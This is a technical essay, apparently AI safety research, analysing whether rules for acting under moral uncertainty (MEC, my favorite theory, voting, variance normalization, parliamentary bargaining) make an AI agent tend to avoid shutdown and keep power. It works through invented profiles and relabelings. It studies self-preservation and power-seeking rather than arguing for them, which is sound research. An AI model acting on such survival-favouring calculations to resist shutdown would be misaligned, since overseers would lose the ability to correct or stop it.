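In an example from Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, MEC's recommendation depends on how the units of two moral theories compare. A lottery winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1000 and giving it to family is worth 10. She has credence 0.6 in a theory on which the charity is worth 40 and family 60. If the theories' units are equal, the expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for family, so MEC recommends the charity. If one unit on the second theory is worth more than 33 units on the first, MEC recommends family.

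The choice in the compromise case is even more sensitive to the exchange rate between theories. If we multiply theory 1's values by 1.5, the averages become 7.53 for shutdown, 7.65 for b1 and 4.9 for b2, and MEC chooses survival. But MEC's tendency to choose survival doesn't depend on the rate we pick. Any fixed rate produces an average, and survival wins in four of the six relabelings of that average, provided the rate stays the same when we relabel the outcomes. So doubts about comparing theories make it hard to predict what an MEC agent will choose, but they do much less to undermine the claim that MEC has this tendency.

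Some theories don't assign numbers to options at all. We can derive numbers from a theory's ranking of gambles. For example, if a version of utilitarianism treats saving one person for certain as exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that Kant's ethics allows anything like this. It ranks murder below lying and lying below failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't seem to make sense to ask which gap is larger. Makins adds that the Ten Commandments don't even rank options by how well they satisfy the commandments.

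MEC isn't defined for theories that only rank options. Suppose theory 1 ranks b1 above shutdown and shutdown above b2, and theory 2 does the reverse. We could give each theory's best outcome a 10 and its worst a 0, but any number in between would fit shutdown equally well. MEC chooses shutdown if we pick 6 and survival if we pick 5. If a designer makes up the missing numbers, the theorem still applies, so the agent has the tendency, but its actual choice depends on which numbers the designer chose. MacAskill and colleagues recommend Borda voting for these theories.

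Makins would rather keep the averaging but apply it to how much the agent would desire each option if a given theory were true. These are all the agent's own desires, so they share a scale, and if they also satisfy the other assumptions, the theorem applies to their average. But Makins allows these desires to include self-interest. If the agent in the compromise case also wanted to stay in operation for its own sake, and this added more than 0.9 to each survival outcome on both theories, b1 would score higher than shutdown.

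The assumption about risk matters because options often have uncertain outcomes. If each theory values a gamble at its expected value, the agent can average over theories and outcomes in either order, and the averaged utility function gives the right value for every gamble. MacAskill and colleagues assume this for simplicity, but they are open to Lara Buchak's view that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. If she is right, they would apply the same weighting to moral uncertainty.

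For instance, an agent might start from the worst value an outcome has on any theory and add the possible gain multiplied by the square of its probability. In the compromise case, b1 is then worth 0.51² × 10, or about 2.6, and b2 about 2.4, while shutdown is still worth 6. Two outcomes with the same average can get different scores, so theorem A.13 doesn't cover this rule when we use the average as the utility function. The rule might still have a power-seeking tendency for another reason.

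Theories that judge acts raise a different difficulty. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that assigns values directly to these five moves and takes the best one tends not to go down, because there are four alternatives. If every move except going down is fatal, the agent tends to die. An MEC agent whose theories all judged acts without regard to their consequences would behave the same way, because averaging the theories' values still assigns values directly to acts.

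Most moral theories that restrict acts also give weight to outcomes. Suppose both theories in the compromise case hold that resisting shutdown is itself wrong, and each subtracts 2 points from any outcome the agent reaches by resisting. If we relabel the outcomes' values but keep this penalty on the act, the best survival outcome is never worth more than 6 − 2 = 4 on average, while shutdown is always worth at least 4.9, so MEC chooses shutdown in all six relabelings and no longer tends to keep power. A penalty of half a point would leave the original count of four out of six unchanged.

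One could avoid this result by including the penalty in the values of the outcomes and relabeling the totals. The averages are then 6 for shutdown, 3.1 for b1 and 2.9 for b2. The theorem applies, and four of the six relabelings again favor survival. But in all four, the theories penalize the agent for accepting shutdown.

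## What property makes a rule inherit the tendency, and do my favorite theory and voting have it?

Neutrality makes a rule inherit the tendency. A neutral rule treats no outcome specially, so relabeling the outcomes in every theory relabels the rule's choice in the same way. My favorite theory is neutral, and so are the usual voting rules if they break ties at random.

MEC didn't need a separate test, because it turns the whole profile into one utility function and theorem A.13 applies to that function. Borda voting uses each theory's ranking separately, so two outcomes with the same average value can get different Borda scores. For rules like this, we have to permute the profile itself.

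### The neutrality test

Suppose a rule chooses shutdown, and we then swap shutdown with b1 in every theory but keep the credences the same. A neutral rule must now choose b1. If the rule chooses at random, its probabilities of choosing shutdown and b1 must swap too. The test doesn't require theories to assign numbers to options, so it also works for theories that only rank them.

Neutrality is a standard condition in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, majority voting is the only method that treats the candidates alike, treats the voters alike, and ensures that a new vote for a candidate never hurts her and always breaks a tie in her favor. Only the first condition, neutrality, matters here. A rule can be neutral without treating moral theories alike, as when an agent always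 follows utilitarianism, whatever its credences.

Suppose B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the set of available options unchanged. Then, for any neutral rule, every orbit of profiles has at least n times as many members that favor B as favor A.

The proof adapts the one for a single utility function. Let f(X, P) be the probability that the rule chooses an option in X when the profile is P. Let φᵢ be one of the n swaps and Bᵢ the part of B that it exchanges with A. If P favors A, then

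f(B, φᵢP) ≥ f(Bᵢ, φᵢP) = f(A, P) > f(B, P) ≥ f(Bᵢ, P) = f(A, φᵢP)

The equalities follow from neutrality, and the weak inequalities hold because Bᵢ is part of B. Each of the n swaps therefore turns P into a profile that favors B.

We also need to know that different swaps never produce the same profile, or we might count some profiles twice. Suppose they did, so that φᵢP = φⱼQ = R, where P and Q both favor A. The swap φᵢ exchanges A with Bᵢ and leaves Bⱼ where it is, so

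f(Bᵢ, R) = f(A, P) > f(B, P) ≥ f(Bⱼ, P) = f(Bⱼ, R)

The same steps starting from Q show that f(Bⱼ, R) > f(Bᵢ, R). The two inequalities can't both be true, so the profiles are distinct. In the compromise case, a shared profile would have to make b1 both more and less likely than b2. The conditions of theorem 3.6 therefore hold, as long as the rule accepts every relabeled profile as an input.

Most of this argument is already in an appendix by Turner and Tadepalli. They define functions that are "invariant under joint permutation", meaning that the output stays the same when all the inputs are permuted together. Their lemma B.9 gives the n-to-1 ratio for any such function that never assigns a set of options a lower probability than one of its subsets. The parameters can come from any collection that is closed under permutation. In the proof of theorem A.13, expected utility is needed only to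 establish this invariance. A neutral rule has this invariance by definition, with the profile as the parameter.

### Checking the rules

MFT passes the test. Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the credences, so the agent still follows the same theory, and that theory's best outcome moves with the labels.

In plurality voting, each theory gives a vote, weighted by the agent's credence in it, to the outcome it ranks first. Borda voting scores each outcome using only how many outcomes each theory ranks above and below it, weighted by credence. Neither rule refers to any particular outcome, so both are neutral. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) discusses "my favorite option", a rule that chooses the option the agent thinks is most likely to be right. This rule is neutral for the same reason.

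In the compromise case, all four of these rules choose b1. Theory 1 has the higher credence and ranks b1 first, which settles the matter for MFT, plurality and my favorite option. The Borda totals are 0.04 for b1, 0 for shutdown and −0.04 for b2. (Giving two points for first place and one for second produces the same winner, by 1.02 to 1.) The relabelings give:

| Shutdown | b1 | b2 | MEC | MFT, plurality, Borda and my favorite option |
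| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | Shutdown | b1 |
| 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | Shutdown | b2 |
| 10, 0 | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | b1 | Shutdown |
| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | b2 | Shutdown |
| 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 0 | b1 | b2 |
| 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 6, 6 | b2 | b1 |

MEC disagrees with the other rules in every row, yet all of them choose survival in four rows out of six.

Suppose the agent can choose any of d outcomes and all relabelings of its profile are equally likely. A neutral rule's choice follows the values of the outcome it originally chose, whatever their new label. Those values end up under each label in exactly 1/d of the relabelings, so the rule chooses each outcome with probability 1/d. With one shutdown outcome and two survival outcomes, an agent using any neutral rule therefore chooses shutdown a third of the time.

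The result also holds for rules that choose at random. In the earlier Pac-Man table, the satisficer and the Boltzmann chooser have quite different chances of survival in individual rows, but both columns average 2/3.

We therefore can't show that one neutral rule is safer than another by counting relabelings. If an agent using MFT would accept shutdown less often in practice than one using MEC, the difference has to come from the theories it actually believes and how much credence it gives them.

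### Rules that fail the test

A rule can fail the test without ignoring morality. Hänni and Popper use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to narrow down which rules are rational. They assume that the agent and all its theories rank gambles by expected value, and that the agent never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Then the agent must maximize a weighted sum of the theories' values, with no negative weights. MEC uses the agent's credences in the theories as weights. MFT gives one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0.

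The theorem doesn't determine how an agent should choose the weights. We could give a weight of 1 to whichever theory ranks shutdown highest, and use the credences only to break ties. An agent following this rule satisfies Hänni and Popper's conditions for any given profile, since it maximizes the values of one of its theories. But the rule is not neutral, and it reverses the tendency. In the table above, the agent would choose shutdown in the last four rows.

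Tie-breaking is a less drastic departure from neutrality. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe someone who can sacrifice her own legs to stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers. Common-sense morality permits her either to do so or to refuse. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that MEC permits both options in such a case only when their expected values are exactly equal. MFT permits both whenever the favorite theory does, although they think other objections to MFT are decisive.

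A designer could use this freedom by telling the agent to shut down whenever its favorite theory permits shutdown. Suppose that theory permits two of the three outcomes and forbids the third. The forbidden outcome can be shutdown, b1 or b2, so there are three relabelings, and the agent shuts down in two of them. If it instead chose at random between the permissible outcomes, it would shut down with probability 1/2 in those two cases and never in the third, for an average of 1/3. The agent follows MFT either way, because it only takes options that its favorite theory permits.

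### The case for my favorite theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended MFT in 2014. As Gustafsson explains, many people already handle moral uncertainty this way. They think of themselves as Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and they try to follow their theory although they know it could be wrong.

The rule also avoids comparing one theory's units with another's. The complaint that MFT ignores the stakes assumes that such comparisons make sense, but Gustafsson thinks they usually seem arbitrary. For example, total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. In a population of eight billion, making one person better off by one unit raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If we treat the two theories' units as equal, average utilitarianism hardly ever affects the decision, and it's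 not obvious what other exchange rate between the units would be right.

This makes an MFT agent easier to predict in one respect. In the compromise case, multiplying theory 1's values by 1.5 changed MEC's choice from shutdown to survival, whereas an MFT agent chooses b1 at every exchange rate.

The theory-splitting objection, that merely dividing a theory into versions can make a rival the favorite, is harder to answer. In reply, Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which their prescriptions differ. A distinction that makes no practical difference then can't affect what the agent does.

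Gustafsson discusses a counterexample to MFT from William MacAskill. Someone is nearly certain that prioritarianism is true but doesn't know how much extra weight the worse off should get. She divides her credence among many versions of prioritarianism, each less credible to her than utilitarianism. All these versions favor the same option in her present choice, though some may disagree in future choices. MFT still tells her to follow utilitarianism.

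Gustafsson answers that the counterexample must rely on one of two assumptions. The first is that she should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is the rule called my favorite option. That rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three theories that rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. If the agent starts with y and is offered one swap at a time, it will trade y for x, x for z and z for y. If it pays a little for each trade, it ends up with y again and less money. The second assumption is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case there is a non-arbitrary way to count theories, and MFT can use it.

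That may be enough to answer the charge that MFT is arbitrary, but how we count theories still strongly affects whether the agent keeps running. Suppose it has credence 0.2 in a theory that recommends shutdown and 0.8 in the view that it should continue. If the second view counts as one theory, the agent continues. If it counts as ten theories with credence 0.08 each, which recommend survival for different purposes, the agent shuts down. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, these theories count separately because they would recommend different actions once the agent continued.

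Their principle can also make MFT non-neutral, as an invented example shows. An agent first decides whether to shut down and, if it continues, chooses later between b1 and b2. It has credence in three theories:

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Shutdown, b1, b2 |
| 0.3 | Shutdown, b2, b1 |
| 0.4 | b1, shutdown, b2 |

The two theories that favor shutdown would disagree about the later choice. Unless the agent is already certain that it won't reach that choice, it has to count them separately. Its favorite theory is then the one with credence 0.4, so it continues rather than shutting down.

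Swapping shutdown and b1 in all three rankings puts b1 first in both theories with credence 0.3, so both prescribe continuing and then choosing b1. They differ only on whether shutdown is better than b2, and the agent never has to choose between just those two. They therefore count as one theory with credence 0.6, and the agent continues again. A neutral rule would switch to shutdown. The other four relabelings give the same result, so the agent keeps running in all six.

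Two theories that favored different survival outcomes would also count separately, so the principle won't always push toward survival. But whether MFT is neutral depends on how we count theories. The test guarantees the tendency only if relabeling the outcomes never merges or splits theories.

Gustafsson describes a variant by Tarsney that groups theories whose values we can compare. The agent adds up the credences within each group and follows the combined recommendation of the group with the highest total. In the compromise case, the two theories share a scale, so they form one group. If the agent combines them as MEC does, it chooses shutdown.

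Gustafsson no longer accepts MFT. He argues that an agent following MFT that expects to learn more about morality can end up with a plan that is worse in expectation than another it could have followed, according to every theory it has credence in. He finds the same fault in Borda voting and my favorite option.

### Voting when theories want different things

Plurality voting solves the theory-splitting problem but introduces a similar problem when votes are split among outcomes. Take the ten theories with credence 0.08 again. If they all rank the same survival outcome first, that outcome gets 0.8 of the vote against 0.2 for shutdown, however finely we divide the theories. If each ranks a different survival outcome first, each outcome gets only 0.08, and shutdown wins. An agent with many uses for its power might therefore give it up because its theories favor different uses.

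My favorite option usually agrees with plurality, but the two can differ when a theory permits several outcomes. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.6, permits b1 and b2, and another, with credence 0.4, permits only shutdown. If plurality divides the first theory's vote equally, b1 and b2 get 0.3 each and shutdown wins with 0.4. Under my favorite option, b1 and b2 each have a 0.6 chance of being permissible, so the agent avoids shutdown.

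Borda voting gives some credit to compromises, although it chose survival in the compromise case. With only two theories, shutdown scores zero for being second on both, because each theory ranks one outcome above it and one below. The result changes if there are three survival outcomes and three equally credible theories, each ranking a different survival outcome first and shutdown second. Shutdown then beats two outcomes and loses to one in every ranking, for a total of 1. Each survival outcome gets 1 point from the theory that ranks it first (3 × 1/3) and loses at least 2/3 of a point in total from the other two, so it scores at most 1/3. The agent therefore shuts down, even though every theory ranks a survival outcome first.

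Adding an option that no theory ranks first can also change the Borda winner. In the original compromise case, suppose the agent can also shut down after a delay, and both theories rank this just below immediate shutdown. The Borda totals become 1 for immediate shutdown, 0.06 for b1, −0.06 for b2 and −1 for delayed shutdown. Borda now selects immediate shutdown because both theories rank it above delayed shutdown. MEC, MFT and plurality make the same choices as before.

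But the new option changes the tendency for all neutral rules. Two of the four outcomes now involve shutdown, so if all relabelings are equally likely, each of these rules leads to shutdown half the time.

### Moving the credences instead

Relabeling outcomes can produce theories that nobody holds. Under the definition of retargetability, we can also keep the theories as they are and reassign the credences among them. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man receives a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1, and survives otherwise.

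MFT works much like that example. If one credence is higher than all the others, each theory has that highest credence in an equal share of the assignments. The share of assignments in which the agent chooses from B therefore equals the share of theories whose best outcome is in B. If only one of six theories ranks shutdown first, the agent shuts down in one-sixth of the assignments.

There is no such link under MEC. The compromise case has only two assignments, because the two credences can either stay as they are or be swapped. An MFT agent chooses b1 in one and b2 in the other, so it survives in both, because both theories rank a survival outcome first. Swapping the credences only swaps the averages of b1 and b2, so an MEC agent shuts down in both.

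MEC can also favor survival more often than the number of theories preferring it suggests. Suppose two theories give shutdown a value of 1 and survival 0, while a third gives shutdown 0 and survival 10. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can be assigned to these theories in six ways. An MEC agent survives in all six, because even when the third theory has a credence of only 0.2, the expected value of survival is 2 and that of shutdown is 0.8. An MFT agent survives only in the two assignments that give the third theory 0.5.

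These reassignments can also leave Borda voting's choice unchanged. In MacAskill and colleagues' example of the judge and the rioting crowd, each of the three theories ranks a different verdict first. The retrial's Borda total is at least 0.62 in all six assignments of the credences, while acquittal's is at most 0.08 and conviction's is always negative. The judge therefore orders a retrial every time, whereas under MFT she would choose each verdict in two of the six assignments.

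For MFT, this way of counting brings back the problem of splitting theories. The earlier agent has credence 0.2 in shutdown and 0.8 in continuing. If continuing counts as one theory, the agent survives in one of the two assignments of those credences. If continuing is split into ten equally likely theories, the agent survives in ten of the eleven distinct assignments, because in those ten the largest credence, 0.2, goes to a theory that favors continuing. But with the agent's actual credences, the same split makes it shut down, because shutdown becomes its favorite theory.

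## When does variance normalization keep the tendency?

Variance normalization keeps the tendency if every outcome has the same weight in the variance. With unequal weights, an agent using the rule can choose shutdown in most relabelings of a profile, or survival in all of them.

The comparison of total and average utilitarianism showed that an obvious choice of common scale can leave the average view with almost no influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that a different choice can do the same to the total view. If we match the two theories' units in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view nearly always wins, even if the agent has much more credence in the total view. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, which they call the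 principle of equal say.

### Why the variance?

Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range, from its worst option to its best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She has credence 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the first as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%.

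The first theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, while the second puts most options close together and a few far away. If both have the same range, the first has a much larger variance. Equalizing the variances therefore shrinks the first theory's range relative to the second's and reduces its influence.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. In one, they note that a theory can't affect the agent's choice if it values all options equally, and they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such uniform theory. In the compromise case, theory 1 values the outcomes at 6, 10 and 0, and the nearest uniform theory values each at 5.33. The straight-line distance between them is √(0.67² + 4.67² + 5.33²), or about 7.12. This is the standard deviation, 4.11, times the square root of the number of options. (Their paper omits this factor,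 which is the same for every theory.) Theories at equal distances therefore have equal variances. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that the straight-line definition of distance isn't obviously the right one, and other definitions lead to other methods, including Lockhart's.

Their other argument for variance normalization is based on voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we slightly raise an agent's credence in one theory without knowing the agent's other credences. The chance that this reverses the agent's ranking of two options is proportional to the gap in value between them according to that theory. If the ranking reverses, the theory gains that same amount. So the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared, which averages twice the variance over all pairs of options. Theories with equal variances therefore have the same expected gain from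 the same small increase in credence.

### Equal weights

In symbols, an agent using variance normalization gives option A the score

p₁ × (u₁(A) − m₁)/s₁ + p₂ × (u₂(A) − m₂)/s₂ + …

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of theory i's values. A theory that values all options equally has a standard deviation of 0, so the agent leaves it unscaled.

In the compromise case, both theories assign the values 6, 10 and 0, though in different orders, so both have a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 4.11. The normalized scores are 0.16 for shutdown, −0.06 for b1 and −0.11 for b2, so the agent chooses shutdown, as it does under MEC. Multiplying theory 1's values by 1.5 changed MEC's choice, but it doesn't change the normalized scores because theory 1's standard deviation is also multiplied by 1.5.

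Relabeling the outcomes leaves each theory with the same list of values. If all outcomes have equal weight, the means and standard deviations don't change, so relabeling rearranges the normalized values in the same way as the original ones. The rule therefore passes the neutrality test, and the n-to-1 ratio holds. In the compromise case, the agent survives in four of the six relabelings.

The theorem only requires each swap to exchange outcomes of equal weight, so the weights don't all have to be equal. If shutdown and b1 have equal weights but b2 has a different one, the swap between shutdown and b1 still works, but the guaranteed ratio falls from two to one.

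### Which options should count?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow normalization, which measures the variance over the options at hand, from broad normalization, which measures it across all the decisions the agent might face. They prefer the broad version, but in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow one.

The narrow version is easier to use because the agent only has to compare the available options. With equal weights, it is also neutral. But it can't represent one decision as mattering more than another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, yet narrow normalization gives both theories the same variance.

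When there are only two options, narrow normalization gives every theory the same gap between them, so it picks the option favored by theories with more total credence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that this can lead to cyclic preferences, as the "My Favorite Option" rule does. MacAskill and colleagues find this less worrying because they doubt others could exploit such an agent.

The same feature makes the agent's choice about shutdown depend on options it wouldn't take. Suppose we remove b2 from the compromise case. Theory 1, with credence 0.51, favors b1, and theory 2, with credence 0.49, favors shutdown. Under narrow normalization, the agent now keeps its power and chooses b1, although it chose shutdown when b2 was also available. Under MEC, it shuts down in both cases.

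The broad version avoids this reversal if the set of options it covers stays fixed. But b2 still affects the theories' scales, even when the agent can't choose it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences has some dependence on irrelevant alternatives, unless one theory alone determines the result.

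### Leaving shutdown out of the variance

Unequal weights can reverse the tendency. In another invented profile, Theory 1 has credence 0.51 and values shutdown, b1 and b2 at 10, 1 and 0. Theory 2 has credence 0.49 and values them at 0, 10 and 4. Suppose the variance covers only b1 and b2, weighted equally.

Over those two outcomes, theory 1's values are 1 and 0, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Theory 2's are 10 and 4, so its standard deviation is 3. We can skip subtracting the means, because that changes every outcome's score by the same amount. The scores are then:

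- Shutdown: 0.51 × 10/0.5 = 10.2
- b1: 0.51 × 1/0.5 + 0.49 × 10/3 ≈ 2.65
- b2: 0.49 × 4/3 ≈ 0.65

The agent chooses shutdown. If the variance covers all three outcomes equally, the standard deviations are about 4.50 and 4.11. The scores become 1.13, 1.31 and 0.48, and the agent chooses b1. The six relabelings give:

| Shutdown | b1 | b2 | Variance over b1 and b2 only | Variance over all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
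| 10, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 4 | Shutdown | b1 |
| 10, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 10 | Shutdown | b2 |
| 1, 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 4 | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 1, 10 | 0, 4 | 10, 0 | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 0, 4 | 10, 0 | 1, 10 | b1 | b2 |
| 0, 4 | 1, 10 | 10, 0 | b2 | b1 |

With equal weights, the agent survives in four of the six. When shutdown has no weight, it survives in only two.

In the first two rows, theory 1 barely distinguishes the two survival outcomes, so its standard deviation is small. Dividing by it magnifies all of the theory's values, including its large gap between shutdown and survival, which the variance leaves out. In the next two rows, theory 2 has the smaller standard deviation, and it also ranks shutdown first. In effect, relabeling the outcomes changes the exchange rate between the theories. The earlier result for MEC doesn't apply here because it assumed a fixed rate.

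When shutdown has more weight, a strong preference about it adds more to a theory's variance, so that theory has less influence. Suppose b1 and b2 share the remaining weight equally. In this profile, the agent survives in two of the six relabelings if shutdown has less than about 16% of the weight. Between about 16% and 54%, it survives in four. Above about 54%, it survives in all six.

If we moved the weights along with the theories' values, the rule would be neutral again. But the weights might represent how often shutdown is an option, and that doesn't depend on which outcomes the theories favor.

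### Where unequal weights come from

In the broad version, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight each option by the probability that it will be available. They take these probabilities from the agent's fundamental prior, its beliefs before it has any evidence. Using its current beliefs instead would change the exchange rate between theories whenever the agent learned something about its future choices.

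Such a prior may not treat shutdown like the other outcomes. Suppose an agent is certain that b1 and b2 will always be available but thinks there is only a 20% chance that shutdown will be. Shutdown then gets 0.2/2.2, or about 9%, of the weight. In the profile above, this is low enough for the agent to shut down in four of the six relabelings. A designer could produce the same effect by estimating the variances from training tasks in which the agent can't shut down.

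The way we count options gives another reason for unequal weights. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we split one option into two morally equivalent versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so we would have to rescale the theories although nothing important has changed. They propose dividing the original option's weight between its two versions.

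That seems sensible, but someone could also regard b1 and b2 as two versions of "keep running". Shutdown would then have half the weight, and b1 and b2 a quarter each. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three theories:

| | Shutdown | b1 | b2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the three outcomes have equal weight, they tie in every relabeling, and an agent that breaks ties at random survives two-thirds of the time. If shutdown has half the weight, the agent survives in all six relabelings. If shutdown has no weight, the agent shuts down in all six.

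These examples exaggerate the effect of unequal weights because they contain only three outcomes. A broad set of options would include many outcomes unrelated to the present choice. If those have nearly all the weight, changing the values of shutdown, b1 and b2 hardly affects either theory's variance, unless some of these three values are extreme. The exchange rate is then almost fixed, and the agent behaves much as it would under MEC, even if shutdown's weight differs from b1's.

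### High stakes and low credence

Normalization also affects what an agent does at its actual credences. Suppose it has credence 0.01 in a theory that assigns 1000 to keeping power and 0 to shutdown, and credence 0.99 in a theory that assigns −5 to keeping power and 5 to shutdown. Under MEC, keeping power scores 0.01 × 1000 − 0.99 × 5 = 5.05 and shutdown scores 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the agent keeps power.

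Under narrow normalization with equal weights, both theories have the same gap between the two options. The normalized scores are −0.98 for power and 0.98 for shutdown, so the agent shuts down. It also shuts down under MFT, because the second theory has the higher credence.

The MEC agent's choice is an example of fanaticism, where a high-stakes theory determines the decision despite its very low credence. Fanaticism can also lead an agent to shut down. If we swap the values of power and shutdown in both theories, an MEC agent shuts down, while an agent using narrow normalization or MFT keeps power. A designer might welcome this kind of fanaticism, for example if resisting shutdown is terribly wrong according to a theory with little credence.

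*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism formally and proves that MEC is as vulnerable to it as a rule can be. In the paper's example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. It has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that values the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and credence 0.01 in a theory of duty that values the left at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. Under MEC, the expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room even though the utilitarian theory favors the left.

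Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and they argue that one can't simply normalize such differences away. They propose replacing the average with a median or with a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme values. They prove that the median rule isn't fanatical at all. In the high-stakes example, the median is −5 for power and 5 for shutdown, so the agent shuts down. In the compromise case, theory 1 has more than half the credence, so the median for b1 is 10 and the agent keeps running. The median rule is neutral, so avoiding fanaticism doesn't remove the tendency.

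Broad normalization gives less protection than the narrow version. In the high-stakes example, the agent still keeps power if

0.01 × 1000/s₁ > 0.99 × 10/s₂

which means that the first theory's standard deviation is less than about 1.01 times the second's. Suppose the first theory values everything except power at 0, and the second has a standard deviation of 5 over all options. The agent then keeps power if that option has less than about 1/39,000 of the weight, which is quite possible in a set that covers everything the agent might ever do. The broad version limits a theory's influence across all decisions, so a theory that is indifferent about nearly everything else can still control this one.

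Not everyone wants to avoid fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. If the possible benefit is large enough, maximizing expected value favors the gamble, however small its probability. Someone who accepts this for ordinary uncertainty has less reason to object when MEC does the same with moral theories. Makins calls this problem "swamping" and describes it as the downside of MEC's sensitivity to stakes, which is also part of MEC's appeal, as in the earlier example about eating meat.

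Normalization gives up some of this sensitivity, which critics object to. Andrew Sepielli argues that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if a theory gives a decision low stakes, we should represent it that way even if the theory then has little influence. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories whose values we can compare. They recommend normalization only for theories we can't compare, where there is no fact about which has higher stakes.

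On their view, whether the agent in the high-stakes example should use normalization depends on whether the 1000 and the 5 are on a common scale. If they are, the first theory really has higher stakes, and normalization would discard that information. If the theories aren't comparable, we could represent the first theory just as well by valuing power at 10 instead of 1000. MEC would then choose shutdown, so it originally chose power only because of the unit we used.

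## Do parliamentary and bargaining rules inherit the tendency?

Parliamentary and bargaining rules inherit the tendency unless they name a particular outcome, such as shutdown, as the fallback when the theories can't agree. A rule that does this favors the named outcome. If the fallback depends only on the theories' values and credences, the rule can be neutral, and the agent then keeps running in most relabelings of the compromise case.

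Unlike MEC and variance normalization, parliamentary and bargaining rules don't need a common scale across theories, because they only use each theory's own comparisons of the options.

### Votes as chances

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a blog post about work with Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom describes a parliament whose delegates bargain in the mistaken belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This belief stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never has to leave a decision to chance. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom calls the model a metaphor and doesn't think it is exactly right.

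In the proportional-chances version, a lottery actually decides what the agent does. But Newberry and Ord also consider having the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, then choosing by plurality, so the two proposals are closer than they seem. Choosing by plurality avoids the risk that a lottery selects an option hardly any delegate supports.

The real lottery is easiest to analyze if the delegates vote on final outcomes and don't bargain. In the compromise case, theory 1's delegates vote for b1 and theory 2's for b2. The agent therefore chooses b1 with probability 0.51 and b2 with probability 0.49, and it never shuts down.

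In general, the chance that the agent picks an outcome in B equals its total credence in theories whose best outcome is in B. Turner and colleagues call this quantity "optimality probability", the chance that B contains the best outcome when a reward function is drawn at random, here with the credences as the probabilities. Their results on distributions, which didn't describe MEC, apply to this agent provided that each theory has a single best outcome and can be written as a reward function.

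In two of the six relabelings of the compromise case, the agent survives with probability 1. In another two the probability is 0.51, and in the last two it is 0.49. Survival is therefore more likely than shutdown in four of the six, and the average survival probability is 2/3, as it is for any neutral rule.

The argument that failed for MEC also works here. If theories with 90% of the agent's credence each rank first an outcome in which it survives, the agent keeps running with probability 0.9, even if those outcomes serve incompatible purposes.

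### When the delegates make deals

Delegates who negotiate may vote for something other than their favorite. In the compromise case, if the delegates make no deal, the lottery is worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 to theory 1 and 0.49 × 10 = 4.9 to theory 2. Shutdown is worth 6 to both, so both sides gain if everyone votes for it.

One side might also hold out for a small chance of its favorite. But any deal that both sides prefer to the lottery gives shutdown at least 81% of the votes, provided no other deal would be better for both. Bargaining therefore changes the outcome from certain survival to very likely shutdown, or certain shutdown if the option with the most votes wins.

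The tendency remains because the delegates would make the same deal over whichever outcome is the compromise, and the compromise is a survival outcome in four of the six relabelings.

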